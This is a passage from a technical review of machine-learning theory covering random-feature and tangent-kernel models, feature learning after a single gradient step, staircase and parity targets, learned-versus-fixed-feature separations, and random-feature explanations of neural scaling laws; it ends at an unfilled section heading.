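Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, measured how much the kernel rotates during training, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between the kernel matrices before and after training. They trained convolutional and fully connected tanh networks to tell aeroplanes from frogs, using 2,048 images, squared loss and small steps, a setting that favours lazy training. The convolutional networks had 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels per layer.

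Kernel rotation generally grew with the ratio of depth to number of channels. At small ratios, it was much larger in convolutional networks than in fully connected networks of matching size. Some deep networks had an initial kernel that hardly varied between random draws but rotated a lot during training, so a predictable initial kernel is no evidence that the kernel stays fixed during training.

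In the convolutional networks with the smallest ratios, the kernel changed by an amount comparable to its own size, but the change was mostly an overall rescaling. Kernel regression without a penalty gives the same predictions when the kernel is multiplied by a constant, so these networks may still predict much like a fixed-kernel method. The results come from a single two-class task, which isn't enough to establish how common this is.

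*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes measurements from earlier work in which the tangent kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs and much more slowly afterwards. Fine-tuning is the practical case closest to lazy training. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) notes that the weights of pretrained models often move so little during fine-tuning that a first-order expansion describes the models well. This expansion is around the pretrained weights, so the approximation is linear in features learned during pretraining, and random-feature theory doesn't apply directly.

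### Frozen networks with more structure

A random-feature map can have several frozen layers. As N grows, the limiting kernel of such a map follows from applying the one-layer formula repeatedly. For ReLU layers, scaled so that every input has similarity 1 with itself, a pair of inputs at angle θ in one layer has similarity

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

in the next. Opposite corners of the square have similarity 0 after one layer, 0.32 after two, 0.49 after three and 0.85 after ten. Depth makes all inputs look alike. After ten layers the constant function takes 90% of the total eigenvalue. The rest becomes more even, with the eigenvalue of x1·x2 rising from 36% to 77% of that of x1. In high dimension, extra random layers change such constants but don't lift the earlier limits on polynomial degree.

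*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) considers the same problem for tangent kernels, whose solution stops depending on the data as depth grows. The paper shows that a suitable choice of depth and stopping time makes the output useful again. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai et al., 2025) reports that adding a layer changed the error of a trained network and the error of its tangent kernel by different amounts. The tangent kernel also predicted about as well as the simpler kernel that ignores the training of the hidden layers.

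Recurrent networks give random features of whole sequences. The state follows h_t = tanh(A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t) with random, frozen matrices A and B, and training sets only a linear readout of h_t. This method is called reservoir computing. Because the slope of tanh is at most 1, each step multiplies the effect of an earlier input on the state by at most the largest singular value of A, so the effect fades if that value is below 1. At 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the effect survives 50 steps, and the readout can hardly use anything older. Finite recurrent networks also deviate more from their infinite-width limit as sequences get longer. Matveev and colleagues cite results showing that the deviations become substantial in linear recurrent networks of width N after a number of steps of order √N, whereas in fully connected networks this happens at a depth of order N.

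Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models*, analyse a transformer that must infer a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains several input-label pairs, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict. A linear attention step reduces the prompt to d(d + 1) numbers, which pass through a frozen random layer of N units and then a trained readout.

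As N, the number n of training prompts and d² grow in proportion, the error matches that of a polynomial model plus noise, as in ordinary random-feature regression. In simulations with d = 80 and 9,600 training prompts, the error peaked near N = n, and a larger ridge penalty flattened the peak. With ReLU labels, ReLU units clearly beat the model without the random layer, but only when prompts contained more than about d examples. Tanh units helped little.

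### Does a random network already contain every useful feature?

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that the lack of feature learning is not why infinitely wide networks underperform. An infinite network contains units with every possible weight vector. If training moved these units, the density of weight vectors would change from ρ(w) to ρ′(w). We can get the same function by leaving the units where they are and multiplying each unit's readout weight by ρ′(w)/ρ(w). Sernau concludes that an infinitely wide network loses nothing when its hidden layers are frozen, and that gradient descent on the readout finds the improvements that moving the units would have brought.

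Sernau trained six-layer transformers on web text, replacing the fully connected blocks with several alternatives. A tangent-kernel block that imitated plain stochastic gradient descent did worse than an ordinary block with a frozen first matrix. Neither block learns features, so feature learning can't explain the gap. A kernel block that imitated the Adam optimiser closed it. The experiment supports the claim about optimisers, but it doesn't test Sernau's prediction that frozen blocks catch up with fully trained ones as the width grows. Sernau leaves that test to future work.

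The reweighting argument is correct for infinitely many units, but at finite width it can require an enormous number of them. Suppose the hidden weights are standard Gaussian and training would shift them all by a vector of length s. The ratio ρ′/ρ then has an average square of exp(s²), so matching N shifted units takes about N·exp(s²) reweighted ones. That is 8,100 frozen units per trained unit for s = 3, and about 7 × 10¹⁰ for s = 5. In 100 dimensions a typical weight vector has length 10, so a shift of 5 isn't extreme. The best readout can do better than plain reweighting, but it is still subject to the limits from the degree and counting arguments.

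Infinite width also does not remove the need for enough samples. Sernau's argument about gradient descent concerns only the training loss, and many functions with zero training loss predict badly on new inputs. The earlier counting bound on samples holds for any number of fixed features.

*NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, argues that in the kernel limit any meaningful detector, such as one for cars, would have to exist at initialisation, which is very unlikely. One commenter replied that useful detectors might be there after all, because large random networks contain subnetworks that perform as well as trained networks. But finding such a subnetwork means using the labels to choose which hidden weights to keep. This changes the features, which a linear readout can't do.

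Transfer means using what a network learned on one task to speed up learning on another. With a fixed kernel, training on the first task changes only the function from which the second task starts. Suppose the second task's target is the negative of the first. The same features are useful for both tasks, but after learning the first task, the model starts twice as far from the new target as it would have from zero. A network that had learned the features could reuse them by flipping the signs of its readout weights.

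*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) estimates when a Bayesian network benefits from changing its hidden units. Such a network combines a Gaussian prior on the weights with a term for the fit to the data. The less likely a network drawn from the prior is to resemble the target, the more samples learning takes. If the hidden units keep their prior distribution, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the target's eigenvalue under the limiting kernel. Units that shift towards the target raise μ, but the prior penalises every shift, and the penalties add up over the units.

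When the kernel's size is fixed, a small μ therefore favours feature learning and a large N discourages it. In the mean-field scaling, however, the prior on the readout shrinks the kernel by a factor of N. The benefit of a larger μ then grows with N as fast as the penalty does, so features can change at any width. The calculation is heuristic, but Rubin and colleagues checked its predictions on fully connected networks with two and three layers, convolutional networks and attention heads.

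## What is gained by training the features?

Training can change hidden weights in complicated ways, so theorists start with a single gradient step. In their cleanest experiment, they draw a random two-layer network, take one large step on the first layer while the readout stays fixed, and then freeze the first layer. They then fit the readout by ridge regression on fresh samples. This last stage is ordinary random-feature regression, except that the features now carry some information about the labels. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the experiment for Gaussian inputs with N, n and d growing in proportion. They used fresh samples because the new weights depend on the first batch, and reusing that batch would make the feature matrix much harder to analyse. The procedure resembles pretraining on one data set and fitting a linear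 readout on another.

### One step adds one direction

Let the weight vectors w_i have length about 1 and scale the readout so that the network's initial output is close to zero. With readout weights a_i of order 1/√N, a step of size η moves w_i by about

η·a_i·(1/n) Σ_j y_j σ′(⟨w_i, x_j⟩) x_j.

For Gaussian inputs, the slope σ′ has average μ1 = E[Gσ(G)], the size of the activation's linear part. If we replace the slope by its average, the movement becomes η·μ1·a_i·β, where

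β = (1/n) Σ_j y_j x_j.

Every unit moves along the same direction β, by an amount proportional to its readout weight. Ba and colleagues prove that the rest of the change is smaller than this rank-one part by a factor of about √N, up to logarithms.

The vector β is the label-weighted average of the inputs, which for a single ReLU neuron pointed along the neuron's weight vector. Suppose the target is g(⟨v, x⟩) for a unit vector v. The mean of β is then g1·v, where g1 = E[G·g(G)] is the size of the target's linear part. With a finite batch, each of the d coordinates also has a sampling error of variance about (E[g(G)²] + τ²)/n, where τ² is the noise variance. The cosine of the angle between β and v is therefore about

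g1 / √(g1² + (d/n)(E[g(G)²] + τ²)).

*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for noiseless labels. The alignment grows with n/d, the number of samples used in the step per input dimension. For a sine target it is 0.68 at n = d, whereas a random weight vector in 2,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with v.

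### Below the error floor of fixed features

Write t for the component of an input along β. If all units start with the same readout weight, as Cui and colleagues assume, the features after the step are σ(⟨w_i, x⟩ + s·t), where s measures the strength of the tilt. When N, n and d are of the same order, ridge regression on these features has the same test error as ridge regression on

m0(t) + m1(t)⟨w_i, x⟩ + m2(t)·g_i,

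where the g_i are independent Gaussians and m0(t) is the average of σ(z + s·t) over a standard Gaussian z. At s = 0 the three coefficients are constants, and we recover the Gaussian model from the double-descent section, which can fit only linear functions. For s > 0 the coefficients vary with t, so the readout can fit nonlinear functions of t. In every other direction it is still limited to linear ones.

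The earlier degree limit on fixed features also holds in this setting. Ba and colleagues show that the error of such features is at least the variance of the target's nonlinear part, whatever the penalty. The table gives this floor as a share of the target's variance for three targets, with the alignment that one step achieves without noise:

| Target g | Floor for fixed features | Cosine with v, n = d | Cosine with v, n = 10d |
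|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 7% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| sine | 15% | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| sign | 36% | 0.62 | 0.93 |

In simulations with d = 2,000, Cui and colleagues found that networks with a trained first layer had errors below the floor. For a tanh target, with N = 2,000 and a readout trained on 4,000 samples, the fitted function along v was a straight line without the first-layer training step. When they added the step, using 5,000 samples, the function followed the tanh closely. Their error formula comes from the replica method, so it lacks a rigorous proof, but it matched the errors of the actual networks.

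One step rarely gives a perfect fit. If all units start with the same readout weight, the readout can combine only two functions of t, m0(t) and t·m1(t), even when β points exactly along v. These are enough when σ = g = erf, because averaging erf(z + s·t) over z gives erf(s·t/√3), so a tilt of s = √3 reproduces the target exactly. For most other pairs of σ and g, some error remains. Starting with readout weights of several sizes helps, because each size gives its own tilt and adds two more functions.

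### How the step size sets the degree

Whether the step brings the error below the floor depends on η. Ba and colleagues found that a step with η of order 1 improves on the initial features, but the model can't beat the best linear predictor. With η of order √N, which corresponds to the maximal-update scaling of the previous section, each weight vector moves a distance comparable to its length, and the model can then beat the linear predictor for some targets.

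Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, worked out what happens at step sizes in between. Expanding the activation in powers of the tilt gives feature i a term in t^k with a coefficient of order (η/√N)^k. Over n samples and N features, this term is a rank-one matrix with a singular value of order √(nN)·(η/√N)^k. The largest singular value of the untrained feature matrix is of order √n, so the degree-k term exceeds it once η is larger than about N^((k−1)/(2k)). The exponents for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and they approach 1/2 as k grows. For N = 1,000, ignoring constants, the second, third and fourth terms cross this threshold at step sizes of about 6, 10 and 13.

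The limiting test error is constant between these thresholds and can drop at each of them. The quadratic term can lower the error only if both the activation and the target have a quadratic component. The resulting drop is proportional to the target's squared quadratic coefficient times the fourth power of the cosine, so a poorly aligned step gains little from higher degrees.

Moniri and colleagues tested this with n = 1,000, N = 500, d = 300 and a ReLU shifted to have mean zero. One target was linear plus noise of variance 1. The other had a quadratic term of the same variance instead of the noise, so the cosine was about 0.79 for both. The errors fell together until the step size η reached about n^(1/4), then separated because only the second target had a quadratic part to learn. The proofs suggest that convergence to the limit can be slow.

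### When the target has no linear part

If g1 = 0, β contains only sampling noise, and Moniri and colleagues show that the step then leaves the limiting error unchanged. The product x1·x2 on the four corners is an example, because the label-weighted average of the corners is zero. The information exponent of a target g(⟨v, x⟩) is the degree k of its lowest non-constant component. Moniri and colleagues cite a result that one step needs about d^k samples to find v, which is as many as a kernel method needs to learn that component.

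A second step on the same batch can do better. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, prove that, with suitable step sizes, this step can find directions whose information exponent is above 1, using a number of samples proportional to d. A second step on new samples finds only directions with a linear part.

Reusing the batch matters because β includes the term y_j·x_j/n from example j itself, and ⟨x_j, x_j⟩ ≈ d is of the same order as n. After the first step, each unit's input on example j therefore contains a multiple of the label y_j. The slope σ′ then depends on the label too, so the second gradient includes averages of y_j²x_j, y_j³x_j and so on. These terms disappear with new samples, which are independent of the first batch. For example, the target y = G³ − 3G, where G = ⟨v, x⟩, is uncorrelated with G, but y³ is correlated with G, since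 E[y³G] = 324. Reuse doesn't help in this way with a target such as G² − 1, because every power of an even function is even and therefore uncorrelated with G.

If the data have enough structure, training can also align individual units with directions that the average misses. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) studies a noisy, high-dimensional version of the four corners. The inputs form four tight clusters, centred at ±μ_a with label 1 and at ±μ_b with label −1, where μ_a and μ_b are perpendicular unit vectors. At the start, a typical unit has a cosine of order 1/√d with a cluster centre, but this is enough to make it active on one of the ±μ_a clusters and silent on the other. If the unit has a positive readout weight, the gradient step then adds a multiple of the centre that activates it. A single step raises the cosine to order 1, and later steps make the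 unit specialise in one cluster.

A network whose width doesn't grow with d reaches an error close to the share of wrong labels in the data. It fits every correctly labeled training example and none of the mislabeled ones, so it doesn't memorise the noise.

These clusters illustrate how features form, but they probably don't show that trained networks need fewer samples than kernel methods. The noise variance in each direction is at most of order 1/d, while the variance along the cluster centres is of order 1. The effective-dimension formula from the section on polynomial targets then gives d_eff = 2, which suggests that a kernel method would also need few samples. A difference in sample size does appear when the target is a product of two bits and all d input bits are uniform. For that problem, Frei and colleagues cite errors of order √(d/n) for trained networks and at least order √(d²/n)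 for kernels.

### Targets that a network learns in stages

Larger gaps come from targets that depend on a few unknown input bits. *The merged-staircase property* compares two such targets, z1z2z3 and z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3, where z1, z2 and z3 are three of d uniform random bits. Any linear method needs order d³ samples to learn either one. A two-layer network in the mean-field scaling learns the second from order d samples, but not the first.

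The difference comes from how the hidden weights grow. The weight of a unit on bit i changes at a rate proportional to

E[(f⋆(x) − f(x))·σ′(⟨w, x⟩)·x_i].

At the start, the weights on the three relevant bits are negligible, so σ′ is almost independent of those bits. Only the weight on a bit that correlates with the target on its own can grow, and in the second target that bit is z1. Once this weight has grown, σ′ depends on z1, so the term z1z2 contributes a nonzero amount, E[z1·σ′(⟨w, x⟩)], to the growth of the weight on z2. After the weight on z2 has grown, the term z1z2z3 makes the weight on z3 grow in the same way. For the target z1 + z1z2z3, the weights on z2 and z3 can each grow only if the other is already nonzero, so in the limit of large d neither grows.

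The general condition is that we can order the target's products so that each one adds at most one bit that hasn't appeared before. The target z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 + z1z2z3z4 satisfies it, and z1 + z1z2 + z3z4 does not. The condition is necessary for learning from order d samples in this setting. It is also sufficient for almost every choice of nonzero coefficients, but some symmetric targets are exceptions. One is z1 + z2 + z1z3 + z2z4, which stays the same if we swap z1 with z2 and z3 with z4. Training preserves this symmetry, so the weights on z3 and z4 remain equal, and the network can't distinguish z1z3 from z1z4. Changing the coefficients slightly removes the problem.

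For d = 100 there are 161,700 products of three bits, so by the counting bound a linear method needs at least 80,850 samples to capture half of the cubic part on average. A fully trained network needs a constant times 100 samples, but the constant can be large, since for general targets the proof lets it grow doubly exponentially with the number of relevant bits. In a simulation with d = N = 100 and batches of 150, a network trained on a four-stage staircase learned the products one after another in order of degree, as the theory predicts.

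If the number of stages grows slowly with d, the network needs only polynomially many samples, while any linear method needs more than polynomially many. The same paper conjectures that order d·log d samples are enough for targets whose products bring in two new bits at once, and that about d^(ℓ/2) are enough when they bring in ℓ > 2 new bits.

### Products of many bits

A single product of k uniform bits has no lower-degree part to start from. Daniely and Malach get around this by changing the input distribution so that only half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all 1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are uniform. For odd k, the label of an input in this second half is the common value of its relevant bits. Each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, and every other bit has none.

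The first gradient step uses this correlation, and afterwards some units compute approximately σ(c·S + b), where S is the sum of the relevant bits and c varies from unit to unit. The product of the bits depends only on S, which takes k + 1 values, so a readout on enough such units can reproduce it. Daniely and Malach prove that order k⁷·log k units are enough for such a readout to exist, but their bound on the error after training becomes small only when the number of units is well above k¹⁶. In a large enough network with a small enough learning rate, the later steps hardly move the hidden weights.

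Their lower bound concerns the hinge loss of any N fixed features with values in [−1, 1] and a readout of norm at most B. For some set of k bits, this loss is at least

½ − B√N/(2^k·√2).

For k = 30, the bound stays above 0.4 unless B√N exceeds about 150 million. It starts at ½ because half of the inputs are easy. Predicting the value of one relevant bit gives the right label 75% of the time.

The exponential gap depends on an input distribution that reveals which bits matter. The proof also uses exact gradients, as if the data were unlimited, and it requires k to be at most of order d^(1/10). If the constant were 1, the proof would cover a product of ten bits only for inputs with at least ten billion bits.

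### An advantage under every input distribution

All the gaps so far assume a particular input distribution. Learning under every distribution is harder, and the theorem of Karchmer and Malach suggested that gradient descent might then have no large advantage over random features. Theorists compare the two using the dimension complexity of a class of two-valued targets, which is the smallest p for which some map φ from inputs to p numbers makes every target in the class equal to the sign of a linear function of φ(x) at every input. If p is small and φ is easy to compute, a linear classifier on φ can learn the whole class efficiently.

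Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked in 2026 whether the converse holds. *VALG* (2026), a paper on an AI system for theory research, gives a precise version of the question. Suppose stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters learns every target in a class, under every input distribution, in T steps. Is the dimension complexity of the class then at most a constant times T·S?

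Patel's *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) gave a negative answer to a related question about algorithms that see the data only through approximate averages. The algorithm in the proof wasn't a neural network, but Barzilai's *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) proved in October that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class.

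The input has d = m³ bits in m blocks of m² bits each. Each block has a rule that requires some of its bits to be on and others to be off. The target is 1 if the input satisfies the rule of at least one block, and −1 otherwise. The learner knows the blocks but not the rules. The class of such targets has dimension complexity at least 2^(cm) for some constant c.

Each block has its own group of hidden units, and each unit receives every bit of its block along with the bit's negation. Exactly m² of these 2m² values are on for any input. Training has two stages.

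1. One step on the hidden layer. For each example in a batch, the algorithm adds independent random noise to every unit's bias and computes the gradient. It then moves each hidden weight and bias by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, ignoring the gradient's size.
2. Stochastic gradient descent on the readout. The hidden layer stays frozen, each step uses a fresh sample, and the problem is convex.

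The noise makes each unit active on a random subset of the batch. A few units happen to be active on only a handful of examples, all of which satisfy their block's rule. In such a unit, the step adds 1 to the weight of every value that is on in at least one of these examples and leaves the other weights unchanged. Because the total number of values that are on is fixed, the unit's input afterwards equals a constant minus the number of possible rule violations, plus a small random part. A possible violation is a value that is on but was not on in any of these examples.

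Suppose a block has four bits and its rule is "bit 1 on, bit 2 off". The examples 1011 and 1001 both satisfy it. Three statements are false for both examples: "bit 1 is off", "bit 2 is on" and "bit 4 is off". The first two are the ways to break the rule, so they are false for any satisfying examples the unit saw. The third is false by chance and could be true for another satisfying example.

The readout then combines counters with different biases into a function that is close to 1 when the input satisfies the rule and close to 0 otherwise. The proof ignores inputs with more than r of the never-seen values on, and the required width depends on r. A unit needs about m²/r examples to make such inputs rare among those that satisfy the rule, and the chance that it is active on exactly the right examples shrinks exponentially with their number. A larger r allows fewer examples, but distinguishing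 zero violations from 1 to r violations then takes a polynomial of degree about √r, and the width must grow exponentially with that degree. The two effects balance at r = m^(4/3), where both exponents are about m^(2/3).

For an error of at most ε, the number of parameters times the number of samples is at most exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))), while the dimension complexity is at least 2^(cm). Within a time budget R, the network therefore learns a class whose dimension complexity is at least R to a power that grows as (log R)^(1/3). This bound exceeds every polynomial in R but is not exponential in R.

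The theorem gives an answer in principle, but only at scales far beyond any real problem. The resources needed for training grow faster than any polynomial in d. If we set all unknown constants to 1 and ε to 0.1, the upper bound on these resources falls below the lower bound on the dimension complexity only when m reaches a few hundred million.

The training procedure also differs from ordinary practice, because the network is wired to match the blocks and the first step adds noise and uses only the signs of the gradient. Barzilai leaves open whether plain stochastic gradient descent without added noise can achieve the same result, so the version in *VALG*, with a fully connected network, is not strictly settled.

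Dimension complexity is also a demanding standard for fixed features, since one map must represent every target without error. Karchmer and Malach's theorem concerns only approximating 99% of the targets. If the theorem applies to Barzilai's algorithm, a number of random features polynomial in the computation used in training would still approximate most of the class.

### When learned features do worse

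Training one layer at a time on separate data doesn't weaken these gaps, because splitting the data into two equal halves at most doubles the number of samples needed, which is negligible next to the difference between d and d³. But training this way limits what we can conclude from the proofs about ordinary training, in which both layers change together on the same examples.

The choice of target matters more. The trained networks outperform fixed features on targets that depend on a few directions an early gradient can find. On other problems the advantage can vanish, and *The merged-staircase property* cites experiments in which the tangent kernel was competitive with a trained network. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies which data distributions allow a single gradient step to lower the error of kernel ridge regression on the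 resulting features.

Learned features can be worse than the random ones they replace, as we can calculate from the equivalent model of Cui and colleagues. Suppose the units are erf and all start with the same readout weight, the step finds v exactly, and the tilt is s = √3, which was perfect for the target erf(⟨v, x⟩). If the target is instead t = ⟨v, x⟩, untilted random features learn it to any accuracy as n/d and N/d grow. After the step, the readout can use only erf(t) and t·exp(−t²), up to constant factors. The best combination of the two leaves 2.0% of the variance of t unexplained, whatever the penalty, width or number of samples per dimension.

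The loss is larger if the target changes after the step. Suppose the new target is ⟨u, x⟩, with u perpendicular to v. The features pass on this linear signal multiplied by m1(t), which is proportional to exp(−t²). The signal is strong for inputs near t = 0 and almost absent for inputs with large |t|, where the erf units saturate. The best readout leaves 1 − √5/3, or about 25%, of the variance unexplained, while the original random features would again leave none. The loss is smaller if the starting readout weights differ in size, because units with weights close to zero hardly move in the step and remain ordinary random features.

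## Do random-feature models explain neural scaling laws?

Large networks improve in a regular way as they grow. A neural scaling law writes the loss as a sum of power laws,

L = L_0 + c_P·P^(−a) + c_n·n^(−b),

where P is the number of parameters, n is the number of training tokens and L_0 is the loss that remains however large both become. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, compare fits for the best-known case, the Chinchilla language models of 2022. The original report put b at 0.28, and a later refit put it at 0.37. Liu and Gore find that a = b = ⅓ fits both Chinchilla and another model family, Farseer. Training costs about 6Pn operations, so with equal exponents the best policy is to increase P and n in proportion. The excess loss L − L_0 then falls as the sixth root of compute, and halving it takes 64 times the compute.

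An explanation of neural scaling laws has to account for why the curves are power laws, what sets their exponents, and why the exponents for model size and dataset size are similar. In a random-feature model, only the N readout coefficients are trained, so N takes the place of the parameter count P.

### Why size and data can have the same exponent

Maloney, Roberts and Sully proposed the standard solvable model in 2022, and *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) reviews it. The input coordinates are independent Gaussians, and coordinate j has variance j^(−1−α) for some α > 0. The target is the sum of w_j·x_j over all j, where the coefficients w_j are random with variance 1, and the labels have no noise. Each of the N features is a random linear combination of the coordinates. The model has no nonlinearity, but we can interpret the coordinates as the eigenfunctions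 of some kernel and their variances as its eigenvalues.

Suppose the model gets the first k coefficients right and sets the others to zero. Its error is the variance of everything it ignores,

Σ_{j>k} j^(−1−α) ≈ k^(−α)/α.

The readout has N trainable weights and n equations to determine them, so k can't be much larger than min(N, n). The loss is therefore of order min(N, n)^(−α), a power law with the same exponent for model size and data.

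With N features and unlimited data, the error formula of Defilippis and colleagues has an effective penalty ν that solves D(ν) = N, where D is the effective dimension, and the error in this model simplifies to νN. With n samples, unlimited features and a vanishing penalty, ν solves D(ν) = n and the error is νn. The error is therefore the same function of N in the first case as of n in the second. For α = 1, it is about 2.5/N or 2.5/n, so 1,000 features with unlimited data give the same error, 0.0025, as 1,000 samples with unlimited features. A predictor that knew the first 1,000 coefficients exactly would have an error of 0.0010.

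For other targets, the exponent also depends on how the target is spread over the eigenfunctions. With clean labels and r ≤ ½, the loss is of order min(N, n)^(−2r/γ), where γ is the decay exponent and r the smoothness exponent from the section on feature counts. The random target above has 1/γ = 1 + α and 2r/γ = α. When r is between ½ and 1, the exponent for data is still 2r/γ, but the exponent for model size stays at 1/γ, so the loss is no longer symmetric in N and n. Label noise also breaks the symmetry, because it lowers the best exponent for data to 2r/(2r + γ) without changing the exponent for model size.

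The argument requires the eigenvalues of the features to follow a power law. Even if the inputs have a power-law spectrum, a nonlinear layer could in principle destroy it. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that when power-law spectra pass through random weights and a nonlinearity, they stay close to a power law at every layer, with a decay that gradually becomes flatter with depth.

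### Training time as a third limit

Ridge regression solves for the best readout at once, but large networks train by gradient descent and may stop early. With unlimited features, gradient flow on the average loss shrinks the error in eigenfunction k by the factor exp(−μ_k·t). By time t it has learned the eigenfunctions with μ_k above about 1/t, which are the first t^γ of them, and the remaining error is of order t^(−2r). Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, give the loss of a finite model as

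t^(−2r) + N^(−2r/γ)

for r < ½, plus smaller terms that depend on both t and N or on the batch size.

Language models see most of their text about once, so t is also roughly the number of samples. One pass over n samples therefore resolves only about n^γ eigenfunctions, compared with about n for an exact fit to clean labels. To balance the two terms, N should grow as t^γ. This is close to Chinchilla's rule, in which parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, only if γ is close to 1.

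Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, analysed training on a fixed set of n samples with noise added to the gradient. The student and the target are linear in the same N features, with eigenvalues k^(−1−α). The error from unfinished learning falls at best as (nt)^(−α/(1+α)). Kramp and colleagues sum the loss over samples, so nt is the training time in the convention above, and α/(1+α) equals 2r for this target. The actual decay is somewhat slower because fluctuations in the data couple the eigenfunctions, so the slowly learned ones delay the others.

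Gradient noise adds an error that grows with time as t^(1/(1+α)). The best stopping time is inversely proportional to the noise strength and depends on neither n nor N. The error at that time falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), apart from a correction for finite N. Simulations with N = 1,000 and α = ½, for which the law gives n^(−⅓), followed it approximately, but the correction was too large to ignore. The student in this model has every feature that the target uses, so a larger N only adds components to learn, and N doesn't measure capacity. The results cover scaling with data and time but don't test the exponent for model size.

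### Rare inputs and real text

In the Gaussian model, every sample contains some information about every coordinate. Sous and Winer instead make most coordinates zero in most samples. Coordinate j is nonzero with probability j^(−α1−1), and its size is then j^(−(α2+1)/2). They compare such coordinates to rare words that matter a lot when they occur.

A readout can't learn the coefficient of a coordinate that never appears in the training data. Coordinate j appears about n·j^(−α1−1) times in n samples, so the data reveal only about the first n^(1/(α1+1)) coordinates. For α1 > 0 the exponents are

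- α1 + α2 + 1 for size,
- (α1 + α2 + 1)/(α1 + 1) for data.

With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0.3, the two exponents are 2.3 and 1.15. A million samples reveal only about 1,800 coordinates, and the double-descent peak moves from N = n to N ≈ 1,800. If α1 is between −1 and 0, the important coordinates appear often enough that the two exponents are equal again.

Sparsity also changes how best to divide compute between model size and data. Sous and Winer take the compute needed to train to completion as N·n·min(N, n). For α1 = 1, the best use of 16 times the compute is to double the model size and quadruple the data. They also tested frozen ReLU features, which the proof doesn't cover. With sparse inputs, the fitted exponent was about 1.5 for model size and 1.2 for data, while with dense inputs an exponent of 1.5 fitted both.

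Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) applied the same kind of calculation to text in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. With a vocabulary of d tokens, an unrestricted bigram model has d² parameters. Enoch and Dohmatob instead gave each token a fixed random vector of length N and trained only an N × d readout. They measured the regret, which is the excess squared error over the unrestricted model on the training data, so it does not include error from generalising to new text.

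By Zipf's law, the ith most common token has a frequency proportional to i^(−z) for some exponent z. This frequency plays the part of the eigenvalue. The regret depends on z as follows:

- If z > 1, it falls as N^(−(z−1)), the power law of the Gaussian model with α = z − 1.
- If z = 1, the share of the initial regret that remains is roughly log(d/N)/log d when N is far below d.
- If z < 1, in the limit of a large vocabulary, it doesn't fall at all until N is a fixed fraction of d.

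For real text, Enoch and Dohmatob measured z = 0.935 on WikiText-2 and 0.944 on OpenWebText2, and their formula closely matched the measured regret on both. For the full OpenWebText2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the formula predicts that about 85% of the initial regret remains at width N = 50, 65% at N = 500 and 39% at N = 5,000. Each tenfold increase in width reduces regret by a larger factor than the one before, so the curve is not a power law. Token frequencies with random embeddings therefore don't produce the power law that language models follow, at least when the prediction uses only one token of context.

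### Does the optimiser change the exponent?

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted the scaling exponent for model size under five optimisers. The inputs had 1,000 coordinates with variances i^(−1−s), the target was a sum of 100 ReLU units, and the student had between 25 and 5,000 frozen ReLU features. They compared plain gradient descent with methods that rescale the gradient so that the student learns low-variance directions faster. The natural gradient fully equalises the learning speed across directions, while the matrix-sign method, which imitates the large language model optimiser Muon, does so partly.

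| Steepness of the spectrum, s | Gradient descent | Natural gradient | Matrix-sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Ramani and Jain's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the optimiser changes the scaling exponent itself, which they also support with a heuristic argument. Gradient descent ran for only 2,000 steps, while the natural gradient solved the least-squares problem directly. On frozen features, gradient descent from zero would eventually reach essentially the same solution. After 2,000 steps at their step size, the estimate t^γ gives about 55 learned eigenfunctions for s = 1 and 14 for s = 2, if we use the input variances as eigenvalues. Adding features can't lower the error from the eigenfunctions that gradient descent hasn't had time to learn, so the curve flattens and the fitted exponent falls.

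Results from large networks give little support for a lasting difference in scaling exponents between optimisers. If Muon had a larger exponent than AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, its advantage would grow with model size. Ramani and Jain cite a study in which the advantage shrank, from a speed-up of about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

Comparisons that explicitly count steps avoid this ambiguity. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) derives the loss of a method that uses only the sign of each gradient component, as a function of model size, number of steps and learning rate. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) uses control theory to find the best learning-rate schedule for stochastic gradient descent in a similar model.

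### Learning from a weaker model's labels

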